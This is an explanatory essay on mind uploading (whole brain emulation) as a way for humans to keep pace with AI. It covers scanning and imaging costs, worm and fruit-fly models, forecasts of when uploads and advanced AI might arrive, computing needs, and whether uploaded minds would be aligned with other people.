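# Mind uploading as a way to keep pace with AI, and whether uploaded humans would be aligned

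## What uploading is, and the two claims made for it

Whole brain emulation, informally called mind uploading, is a proposed way of copying a mind into a computer. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes a model so faithful that it behaves "in essentially the same way as the original brain". An upload is a running emulation of a particular person, and the original is the biological person whose brain was scanned. No upload exists, and neuroscientists have yet to faithfully emulate even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons compared with about 86 billion in a human.

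Uploading comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because some people think it could help humans keep up. If AI systems come to think faster and better than any biological brain, perhaps human minds running on computers could match them. Supporters often add that uploaded minds would be safer than AI because they would start out with human values. The first claim is about ability and the second is about motives, and evidence for one does little to support the other.

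### From brain to running model

Work on a brain would ideally begin while its owner was alive, with recordings of neural activity, because wiring alone does not reveal when or how strongly a neuron fires (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*). After death, technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, remove it and cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, which destroys the brain. Electron microscopes image the slices finely enough to show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

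To run a connectome, someone has to translate it into a model that gives every cell a type and a set of rules for how it responds to incoming signals, how its synapses strengthen or weaken with use, and how hormones and other chemicals alter all of this. Some of that information can come from the recordings and some from molecular labels in the tissue, and the rest has to be inferred. Davy Deng, one of six researchers who speak in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, argues that the wiring diagram must leave out something essential, because biologists know the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* well and still cannot reproduce its brain activity in a computer.

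The finished model also needs a simulated body and world, or a robotic body. Sights and sounds must reach it as neural signals, and its own signals must be turned into speech or movement. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) expected that an upload without such a connection would probably go mad or attempt suicide. He thought even crude fingers and eyes might be enough for one to write novels or do mathematics.

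Proponents hope that uploading a brain won't require understanding how it produces thought. Hanson compares it to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without knowing how the program works. Sandberg and Bostrom say whole brain emulation is feasible only if there is a level below which the finer details don't affect the brain's larger-scale activity, much as a computer's logic doesn't depend on the exact currents in its circuits.

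They also hold an emulation to a stricter standard than a simulation. Suppose the brain's state x changes under inputs I by some rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the brain produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own rule F *simulates* the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It *emulates* the brain if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. A model that only simulates the brain can pass every test anyone has thought to run and still behave differently from the original in a new situation, where someone worried about an upload's motives would most want assurance.

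Even a true emulation would not behave exactly as its original would. Brains are plausibly chaotic, so tiny differences grow, and the realistic standard is that an upload stays within the range of things its original might have done. Fidelity, meaning how closely an upload's thought, learning and motives match those of its original, comes in degrees. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success includes a "species generic" emulation, which behaves and learns like a human being but doesn't resemble any particular person. The next level is an individual emulation, which keeps most of one person's memories and skills. A generic emulation might do plenty of useful work, but nobody could select it for its good character.

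### Neighbouring technologies

Brain implants, such as those Neuralink and Synchron are developing, connect a living brain to a computer. The thinking still happens in biological tissue, so neurons still limit its speed. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes work on emulation, treats implants as a separate route to safer AI, one that is slow, expensive and risky.

De novo AI, which includes today's leading systems, is AI that engineers build without copying a brain. Large language models learn to reproduce a good deal of human behaviour from human writing. Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey of the field, says in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that they are brain simulators "in a sense", because they replicate some of what people do without the brain's architecture.

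Neuromorphic AI borrows mechanisms from the brain without reproducing any particular person. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) favour borrowing selectively, for example the robustness of human perception or the capacity for cooperation. They warn that copying a brain directly would also copy its biases and its tendency towards conflict. A partial brain emulation is a working model of some of the brain's mechanisms, but not of a whole person. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* counts even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron as a partial emulation.

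The hardest case to keep separate is the learned upload, a model trained to imitate someone from their behaviour or from brain recordings, without a full brain scan. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It might reproduce the person's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. A true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the structure of the brain that wrote it. Other sources are less strict. *3. Uploading*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts a well-trained imitation as an upload if it is accurate enough, and *Alignment as uploading with more steps* bases a plan for safe AI on imitating a person.

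### What "aligned" can mean

Here, an AI system is aligned if it reliably acts for the good of the people it affects. Usage varies. In *Against Safety and Alignment*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2025) calls a system aligned if its goals match human goals, and safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests. Neither definition specifies which humans, and this matters a great deal for uploads.

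A system is aligned by default if it turns out aligned without any special work to make it so. *Different senses of alignment by default* sorts opinion about AI into five positions, from the belief that alignment is guaranteed to the belief that it is nearly impossible. The most optimistic position is that a sufficiently advanced mind will behave well because it is advanced. The hope for uploads rests instead on inheritance, since their values are supposed to come with the brain. Part of that hope is that uploads would turn out better than ordinary AI, so it weakens if ordinary AI is turning out well anyway. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, agarriga argues from the record of language models that ordinary AI is, roughly, turning out well.

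Talk of uploads "having human values" tends to run together three conditions:

- The upload has human values. It wants company, comfort, fairness, status and sometimes revenge.
- The upload is aligned with its original. It acts for that one person's good.
- The upload is aligned with people in general.

Perfect copying delivers only the first. A copy need not be loyal even to its original. Hanson describes an upload that agrees to be copied, and assumes for simplicity that the original keeps the unique possessions (a painting, a spouse, a job) while the copy starts from scratch. Without that assumption, the two would have reason to quarrel. A copy that inherits the original's self-interest and love of the painting wants the painting for itself, and better copying only makes it want the painting more.

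Having human values would not be enough to make an upload aligned with everyone else. *3. Uploading* points out that Joseph Stalin had human values, and that people who were aligned with one another would never have needed locks. The essay requires an aligned agent to have no self-interested desires, which rules out every human who ever lived, including many whose neighbours have good reason to trust them. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* uses a lower standard and describes an upload as "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense" (AGI is AI with general abilities at or above the human level). It compares the upload with an AI that would probably wipe out humanity, and an ordinary decent person does look aligned next to that. The comparison does not settle whether ordinary decency is enough for a mind with extraordinary power.

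### The two claims, and three jobs for an upload

The first claim is that uploads could keep pace with AI. They would have to arrive in time, and then compete with AI in speed, numbers and ability. The second claim is that uploads would be safe because they would inherit human values.

*3. Uploading* accepts most of the first claim and rejects the second. It argues that uploads could run fast, back themselves up, copy themselves and merge with near-copies, but that none of this would make them kinder, and it concludes that uploading is more dangerous than AI. The second claim could also hold without the first. People might have every reason to trust a faithful emulation of a conscientious person, but it would still fall behind AI if it thought no faster than the original and cost a fortune to run. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, expects emulations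 to be about that slow and expensive, though it also doubts that they would be trustworthy.

The claims can also conflict. If a project cannot recover some of the brain's learning rules from the tissue, it can train an artificial network to fill the gap, and the result may work very well. But *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* warns that each such patch adds something capable and inhuman, and so weakens the argument from inheritance.

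Proposals for uploading give uploads three roles. As *competitors*, they would keep humans economically relevant by working at a level that biological people could no longer reach. The neuroscientist Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, argues from natural selection that minds able to move to new substrates will come to occupy most of the places where minds exist, so people who want their own minds to survive should want that ability. As *researchers*, many fast copies of trusted people would work on AI alignment during the critical years and solve it sooner than biological scientists could. As *guardians*, one upload or a small group would raise its own intelligence and use it to prevent anyone from building an AI that kills everybody.

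These roles depend on the two claims to very different degrees. A competitor needs the first claim to be true, but it can be as selfish as any other market participant, at least if the law can restrain it. Researchers need both claims to be true to some degree, but biological colleagues could check some of their work, and a modest speed advantage might still be useful. The guardian needs both to be true almost in full, because it has to outmatch the people building AI and then be trustworthy with the power this gives it.

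### How the idea became a response to AI

Hanson's 1994 essay began from the opposite expectation, that writing an intelligent program might prove so hard that people would learn to copy brains first. The consequences it described were mostly economic. Uploads would multiply as fast as factories could make hardware for them, wages would fall towards the lowest that any upload would accept, and selection among copies would begin to reshape human values. Hanson recommended accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them. The essay did not present them as a defence against AI, because its scenario had no human-level AI.

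Koene proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000. In May 2007, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a two-day workshop that led to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which surveyed scanning methods and estimated the computing power required. They gave neuroscience, economics, personal survival and philosophy as reasons for interest in emulation. They described AI as a possible spin-off and as a rival technology that might be developed first. Koene, who took part in the workshop, later told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, that the document was not a roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with capturing the brain's structure and hardly at all with working out what each piece does.

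Safety gradually became a central concern in discussions of uploading. A reading list on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, includes a 2012 conference talk by Carl Shulman titled "Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?", so by then at least one person was treating the uploads themselves as the alignment problem. In May 2024 the Foresight Institute brought 60 experts to Berkeley to discuss whether emulation and related neurotechnology could help align AI with human values. A year later Zanichelli and colleagues listed easier alignment among the motives for the field, but their survey did not cover ethics or the preservation of personality.

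The expected order has since reversed, which makes Hanson's "if" the weak point of the plan. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts human-level AI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, with emulation coming later.

### The questions to settle

The researchers in the McGovern Institute's article disagree about whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as its original. The two claims concern what uploads would do, so a reader can judge them without taking a side in that dispute.

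The questions below run in order of dependence, so that a firm "no" near the top makes several of the later ones academic.

1. Could uploads arrive early enough to matter, either before AI overtakes humans or soon after?
2. Could they then match it? That depends on how able they are, how many the world's computers could run, and their speed-up factor, which is how many times faster than a biological brain an upload runs.
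3. How much of a person's values would survive the copying, given that every scan will miss something?
4. Would a faithful copy be aligned with anyone other than itself?
5. Would its values last? A mind that runs fast, copies itself and edits itself may undergo value drift, a change in what it wants that its earlier self would not have approved.
6. Does research on uploading reduce the risk from AI, or does it teach AI developers how brains work long before anyone gets an upload?
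7. Whom should a project upload, and what limits could hold a mind like that once it is running?

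## Estimating whether uploads could arrive in time

One of the most ambitious plans for human uploading aims to finish before 2040. Its main advocate, the researcher David Dalrymple (known as davidad), said it might work on that schedule "given unlimited funding". He discussed the plan in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written dialogue with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety organisation), and the dialogue's organiser, Jacob Lagerros. They discussed a price of about $500 billion over 15 years. Even if the plan stayed on schedule, uploads would arrive roughly a decade after some forecasters now expect AI to overtake the best human researchers.

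To meet or beat that schedule, a project would have to preserve a brain, image it, read its proteins as well as its wiring, work out how the cells behave, model how they learn, and check the result. Progress on these steps is very uneven.

### Preserving and imaging the tissue

Researchers have preserved and imaged the whole brains of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons, in enough detail to show synapses. In mammals, they have done this only for pieces of the brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely reconstructed volume of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, and current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly 0.00007% of the whole brain. People fully checked the tracing of 104 of its roughly 16,000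 identified neurons.

Electron microscopy of a whole human brain would require cutting perhaps 30–40 million slices, and some would be lost. When a reader of davidad's dialogue asked what would happen if 1% of the tissue went missing, another answered that it depends on where the loss occurs. People can lose many scattered neurons without noticing, but losing 1% is enough to destroy the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain, and leave someone looking brain-dead.

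Tracing neurons used to account for most of the cost of a connectome. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million, and that human proofreading of the traced neurons would cost another $7–21 billion (Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*). The cost per reconstructed neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, a mouse's 70 million neurons would still cost $7 billion, and a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion, so a human connectome is affordable only if software does nearly all the proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the newest methods cut key error rates by a factor of ten or more, which reduces the cost of proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain to about the cost of imaging it.

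### Reading the proteins

davidad expected the plan to get stuck on a chemical problem. His reasoning starts from how quickly people react. Individual neurons must respond faster still, too fast for chemicals to diffuse much further than the narrow gap at a synapse. Whatever else matters on that timescale must be electrical, and voltages in tissue exist only across membranes. A scan could therefore ignore most of what is inside a cell.

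Proteins embedded in a neuron's membrane turn incoming chemicals into voltages and control how those voltages grow and fade. davidad bets that at least dozens of kinds behave differently, and a scan would have to measure the density of each kind across every neuron. He put the chance that these proteins would be a blocker at about 70%, and the chance for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, at about 30%.

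Electron microscopes show shape but very little chemistry. Expansion microscopy shows more of the chemistry. Technicians infuse the tissue with a gel that swells, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses, and attach fluorescent tags to chosen proteins. They can tag only a few proteins at once before they run out of distinguishable colours. davidad suggested washing out one set of tags and adding another, many times over, or building each tag from several dyes joined together like a barcode. Laboratories already do the washing on a small scale. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts current practice at four to six proteins per imaging pass and up to 20 over repeated rounds. That is short of "dozens", though not hopelessly so, and every round adds its own imaging time.

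### The price of a scan

Lagerros asked davidad to multiply out the cost of the expansion route, which he had not done before.

1. The human central nervous system occupies about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Swelling it 11 times in each dimension multiplies the volume by 11³, or 1,331, which gives about 1.9 cubic metres.
2. A light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin plane at a time, covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second. The job takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds.
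3. Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so a ten-year deadline requires about 600,000 microscopes.
4. At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion, before any research or running costs.

At one per square metre, the microscopes would fill a hall about 780 metres on each side. Mass production might greatly reduce their price. If each doubling of output cuts the unit price by 20%, then after 19 doublings a microscope would cost 1.4% as much as the first.

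davidad then costed the same scan with a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. X-rays pass through thick tissue, so the imaging goes much faster. He assumed 600 seconds per cubic millimetre of expanded tissue and a further tenfold gain from research, and arrived at about 3,000 years of beam time. Over ten years that takes 300 beamlines at $10 million each, or $3 billion. Without the hoped-for tenfold gain it would be more like $35 billion.

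The larger assumption is that software can predict receptor densities from shape, for instance from a synapse's size and the type of cell it belongs to. The cheap version depends on this because X-ray imaging can distinguish very few kinds of tag. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has proposed something close to it. davidad doubts it, because he thinks the brain stores memories partly in the relative densities of receptors at different synapses. Testing the assumption requires measuring receptors, so researchers have to solve the protein problem either way. If the assumption proved true, technicians could use the slow method on samples from each brain area and X-rays for everything else.

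Estimates for the X-ray route also vary widely. Logan Collins, who proposed it, expected scanning to take about one year, while davidad calculated 3,000 years. The finer resolution in davidad's calculation accounts for a factor of about ten. davidad guessed that much of the rest came from Collins's optimism about combining several future improvements.

Newer estimates make the protein-reading route look much less demanding than it did in 2023. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calculates that the most advanced expansion method, in its current form, would need about 900,000 microscope-years for a human brain. Pairing the method's tissue preparation with existing, faster optics would cut this to about 16,000.

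| Method | Estimate from | Instrument time | Instrument cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion, light-sheet | davidad | 6 million microscope-years | $120 billion | Tags can distinguish enough proteins |
| Expansion, synchrotron | davidad | 3,000 beamline-years | $3 billion | Shape predicts receptors; scanning gets ten times faster |
| Electron microscopy | *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* | 190,000 microscope-years | About $100 billion | Shape is enough |
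| Expansion, faster optics | *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* | 16,000 microscope-years | About $4 billion | The untested pairing works; one round of staining |

Five rounds of staining would raise the last figure to about $20 billion. An industry that attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year, as AI does, could afford any of these sums. The world could probably pay for a human brain scan if it wanted one badly enough, but it is much less clear what it would do with the scan.

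### From a wiring diagram to a working brain

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the longest-running test of whether behaviour can be predicted from wiring. Biologists published its connectome in 1986. The best current model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the worm's 302 neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and drives a simulated body that zigzags realistically towards food. Its builders could check only five of their model neurons against electrical recordings. They used optimisation to adjust the synapses' properties until the network's activity resembled a real worm's.

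In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, biologists used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the connectome, or wiring map, did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 signalling molecules called neuropeptides, and no simulation includes them.

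A shortage of data limits how well a network can be trained directly on neural recordings. In one project, a network trained on pooled recordings from 284 worms could predict neural activity about 20 steps ahead, or roughly 14 seconds. If its errors kept shrinking at the same rate as data grew, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Work on the fruit fly has produced better results, and one very bold claim. On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg (2026) announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that his company, Eon Systems, had uploaded one. He said the simulated fly achieved "91% behavior accuracy" using four ingredients: the graph of connections, weights based on the number of synapses, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple model neuron that adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires.

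Two days later Eon Systems published a longer and more modest account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which does not repeat the percentage. The fly's brain is a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Every 15 milliseconds the program feeds simulated tastes and touches to the matching sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and moves a virtual body with 87 joints. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean itself when virtual dust builds up, then carries on and eats.

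Much of this does not come from the connectome. The walking comes from separate controllers that engineers trained to imitate real flies. The brain model steers these controllers through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that run from a fly's brain to its body, and the team set the strength of each one's effect by hand. The company calls the fly's vision somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on the fly's behavior. The company compares the arrangement to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

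Braathen, a poster on the EA Forum, had been inclined to think the simulated fly might feel pleasure and pain, but became much less confident after reading the technical account and doubted that this was a whole-brain emulation at all. Eon Systems itself criticises the simulation in more detail. It acknowledges that hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing, and warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can recover an animal's full range of behaviour. The Shiu model is still impressive because it recovered real circuits for feeding and grooming from the wiring and a crude model of the neuron. However, biologists already knew those behaviours, and knew which neurons to stimulate and which to watch.

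Better maps will let modellers replace some of the improvised parts of their models. A connectome published in *Nature* in June 2026 traces how the fly's nervous system connects with its body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a system of local circuits that challenges the idea of central control. In September, Google and the Janelia research campus published a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) call it the largest brain map to date. If local circuits control much of a fly's movement, then a brain model attached to borrowed walking software is a poor test of how far wiring explains behaviour.

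The larval zebrafish may soon provide a fairer test. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish, about once a second for two hours, while it responded to nine kinds of visual task. They are now mapping the same fish's wiring, so modellers will be able to check predictions based on its wiring against its recorded activity.

No such check is likely soon for mammals. The largest mouse recordings cover about a million neurons, around 1% of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues think physical limits will keep whole-brain recording at this resolution out of reach for the foreseeable future. A mouse or human emulation would therefore have to infer most of its dynamics from structure, using rules that researchers have yet to work out in smaller animals.

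### Why a model that cannot learn is not yet an upload

A real fly responds differently after it has eaten or learned to associate a smell with danger. Eon's fly has no such history, and its synapses keep the strengths they started with. The team tested it only for behaviors common to flies, not for anything a particular fly had learned. An upload is supposed to be a particular individual who goes on living, and a person whose synapses never changed could not remember in the evening what happened that morning.

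*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls this the frozen-weights approximation and expects it to give plausible behaviour for seconds or minutes. davidad has the same worry about his own plan. He wrote in the comments on the dialogue that uploads made by any process he knew of "would probably be unable to learn or form memories". He added that he thought even uploads that could learn would not save the world, which is partly why he no longer works on uploading.

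Some readers thought a frozen upload might still be useful. One imagined scanning a mathematics olympiad champion just before the exam, and guessed that the upload would do about as well as the original. Another accepted this but pointed out that the champion had needed months of practice to get that good. A frozen copy of a great physicist would know a lot of physics but could not build new knowledge on it, which is most of what anyone would want the copy to do.

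The argument davidad used for ignoring most of the cell is also weaker for learning, because it is based on fast reactions and learning is slow. Another reader of the dialogue cited worms that reset their preferred temperature through chemical changes inside a neuron. These changes take several hours and require the cell to make new proteins, and a scan that recorded only membranes and synapses could miss them.

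To model learning, researchers would need data on how each type of neuron changes after particular inputs. Imaging synapses in enough detail destroys the tissue, so researchers cannot follow them across a living brain for days. They can instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and take them apart at set times to measure the changes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows whether an emulation would need closer to a million measurements or a hundred million.

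### Copying a brain without understanding it

The day after the dialogue appeared, Steven Byrnes (2023) challenged the idea that neuroscientists could copy a brain piece by piece without knowing what the pieces are for, in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. Byrnes, who studies the brain for its bearing on AI safety, also wants a human connectome, but he doubts that measuring each kind of neuron, modeling it and connecting the models would then produce a mind.

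His first example is the release of milk during suckling, when certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release pulses of the hormone oxytocin. A programmer who knows this pattern can easily imitate it, but researchers took decades to reproduce it from the properties of the cells. The 2008 model that succeeded had neurons releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. Similarly, about thirty neurons control the rhythm of the lobster's stomach. Biologists know how these neurons connect, but after decades of recording and modelling they still cannot fully explain how the rhythm arises.

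Several of Byrnes's other examples involve time. An animal that falls ill a few hours after trying a new food learns to avoid it, apparently because the taste sets off molecular changes in some neurons that last for three to eight hours. A laboratory that assumed only the last few seconds mattered when testing those neurons might get data that made no sense. Some neurons change their behaviour permanently by changing which genes are active, and some glial cells change gene activity over the course of a day. Metabotropic receptors, a common type, set off chains of reactions that can do almost anything to a cell over almost any period. The thalamus also has three-way synapses in which one neuron runs backwards.

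Byrnes quotes the main counterargument, from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Hanson argues that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts that carry signals should be well insulated from the rest of the cell's chemistry. Artificial ears and eyes already work on this principle. But the engineers who built artificial ears knew what an ear has to send to the brain, and Byrnes argues that nobody knows what most of the brain's circuits have to output.

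The failure to upload *C. elegans* is weaker evidence against human uploading than it looks. davidad worked on uploading the worm and was still hopeful about humans in 2023. Byrnes concedes that the failure does not settle the matter. For most of the time researchers have been trying, the tools for recording and stimulating the worm's neurons were immature, and even now fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

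A reader who replied to Byrnes suggested skipping the modeling of cells. His group would film a mouse in a laboratory full of sensors, train a network to behave exactly like it, and then train a second network to predict the first network's parameters from brain scans. That might well be quicker, but it would produce a learned upload, not an emulation. Another reader trusted only copies that simulate every neuron, because any simplification might leave out something nobody had noticed.

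Byrnes's most persuasive argument is that a faulty simulation would be hard to repair without knowing what its circuits are supposed to do. The team would have to find out whether the fault lay in the code, the scan, the cell measurements or some process that nobody thought to include. Another participant in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* thought the plan would most plausibly fail because nobody would manage to connect living tissue, scans and simulations in a loop that exposes mistakes. With so many adjustable numbers, researchers could tune a bad model until it fitted well.

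davidad proposed practising on organoids, small clusters of human brain cells that biologists grow in a dish. Researchers could record an organoid while it was alive, then slice and scan it, and see whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recording. At the time, nobody was really trying this. An organoid also has no behaviour or memories to check, whereas a worm could learn where to forage before the scan and the model could then show whether it remembered. Sandberg's idea was to start from an artificial network whose function is known, disguise it as biological tissue, generate fake scans, and ask the pipeline to recover the function. This would catch errors in the software, though not a biological process that everyone had overlooked.

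### How the dates compare

Forecasters have recently moved their dates for human-level AI much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the AI Futures Project, forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. A company would rather rely on such AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

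Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecast depends heavily on an uncertain number. Some of the same forecasters had been more cautious that February, when *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

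Emulation forecasts fall in a different range. Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. His forecast depends on emulation first working in a brain of under a million neurons, and he says the human date could slip by another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute also forecasts a few decades. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* notes that even Schons's human date seems to refer to a generic brain that cannot learn, so an upload of a particular person would take longer.

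Even if AI arrived ten years later than Lifland and colleagues forecast, it would still come before uploads on Schons's dates, and at about the same time on davidad's. But davidad's schedule assumed unlimited money from 2023 onwards, which the field did not receive. The field could not spend that money quickly now either, because a billion dollars is perhaps 10 to 50 times what emulation research receives in a year, and new laboratories take years to staff.

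### Whether AI could build uploads in time

Supporters of uploading can reply that AI will speed up this research too. It has already sped up some of it. According to davidad, deep learning began to transform neuron tracing in 2017. He expected AI to help next with modelling a nervous system from its connectome, then with steering microscopes to collect more information from less light, then with designing the microscopes and the machines that slice tissue. He ranked planning the manufacture of a vast number of instruments, and maintaining them, as the hardest part to automate.

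*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates how long the physical steps would take if human-level AI arrived tomorrow and all the analysis took almost no time. Neurons in a dish would still need one to three months to mature, and working out how they learn would take at least two batches, so this stage would take three to twelve months. Scanning a mouse, running the emulation and comparing it with mouse behaviour would add two to four months, and scanning a human would add another two to four.

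The order matters because the scan destroys the brain, so a team that later found it had failed to record an important protein could not scan it again. The total would be around six months if simulations replaced most of the experiments, the team made no mistakes and it had about $10 billion of equipment. More than a year is more realistic, and a careful team might want to upload a monkey first.

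A year is very fast by the standards of neuroscience, but that year starts when AI is already at or above the human level. If Lifland and colleagues are roughly right about the pace after that point, the first upload would wake up among AI systems much more capable than the ones that helped to make it. In that case, uploads could not solve alignment before the dangerous systems arrive, or prevent anyone from building them. One reader told Byrnes that if emulation is harder than AI, people should leave it to AI. Byrnes answered that this ignores the reason for wanting uploads early, which is the fear that AI might kill everyone. That fear is a good reason to want uploads sooner, but neurons would still take as long to mature.

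If governments deliberately paused AI at a level where it could help with neuroscience but was not yet out of control, waiting a year for uploads might be acceptable, and starting early could matter. Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and uploads need T months. The benefit of finishing Δ months sooner is the chance that the pause collapses during the months saved, about hΔe^(−hT). This is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT).

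*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that $100 million spent before human-level AI would save about 0.3 months. With T at 12 months, that raises the chance of uploads arriving in time by at most 0.9 percentage points. If early work could save six months, the same formula would give about 18 points, though the formula is only a rough guide for a saving that large. The estimate is low because the memo predicts that AI will redo most of today's research faster and better. Early work on the rules by which neurons learn is the best candidate for saving months. Almost nobody is doing it, and it is unclear how far anyone could get before AI is good enough to help.

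## Comparing the speed, number and ability of uploads with those of AI

Whenever uploads arrive, they will have to keep up with AI that other people are still improving. Koene argues that in this kind of competition, natural selection will favour minds that can move to new hardware. He thinks human brains are poorly suited to it because evolution shaped them to pass on genes on one planet, while people care more about the survival of their minds than of their DNA. He considers emulation the most conservative of six ways to free a mind from biology, because it re-creates the brain's existing operations on other hardware. Every operation would then be open to inspection, so people could try gradual changes to their abilities and even to what they find rewarding.

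The argument gives people a reason to want adaptable minds, but much less reason to think that uploads would outcompete AI. Selection would favour whatever did the same work with the fewest resources, whether or not it had once been a person. Uploading frees a mind from slow neurons, but AI built from scratch never had them and doesn't have to keep a brain's design.

Koene also suggested that human intelligence may be so finely balanced that most modifications would endanger survival, which would be a problem for a plan that depends on modification. He thought truly general superintelligent AI might be impossible, because a mind with no fixed drive to survive could turn passive or lose out to minds that had one. But an AI system doesn't have to want to survive, because companies will keep running it for as long as it is useful.

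An upload could keep pace with AI by thinking faster, running in more copies, or thinking better. Ten copies at normal speed do as much thinking in an hour as one copy at ten times normal speed, but the single fast copy is often more useful because some steps have to wait for others. If N copies can share a fraction p of a task and one copy has to do the rest alone, the group finishes 1/((1 − p) + p/N) times as fast as a single copy would. When p is 0.9, a thousand copies finish about ten times as fast, and a million are hardly any faster. One upload running at a thousand times normal speed would finish the same task in a thousandth of the time.

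### How much computing an upload needs

The computing load of emulating a brain depends mostly on how much biological detail the model has to include, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the load for several levels of detail by multiplying the number of parts a model must track, the operations each part requires per time step, and the number of steps per second. For the brain's electrical activity, they divided the neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments. Each compartment needs about 1,000 operations per step, with 10,000 steps per second, so emulating the brain in real time takes 10²² operations per second.

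The table below converts their figures into numbers of chips, based on a chip that does 10¹⁵ useful operations per second and has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. This is roughly the specification of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Chips for the arithmetic | Memory (terabytes) | Chips to hold the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 50 | 625 |
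| Individual neurons that fire | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10²² | 10 million | 10,000 | 125,000 |
| Small molecules within neurons | 10²⁵ | 10 billion | 1 million | 12.5 million |

If it is enough to track which neurons fire, the arithmetic for running one upload in real time takes 1,000 chips. Running it 1,000 times faster takes a million chips, provided the work splits evenly among them. If the model also has to include electrical activity within neurons, the upload needs ten million chips to run in real time and ten billion to run 1,000 times faster.

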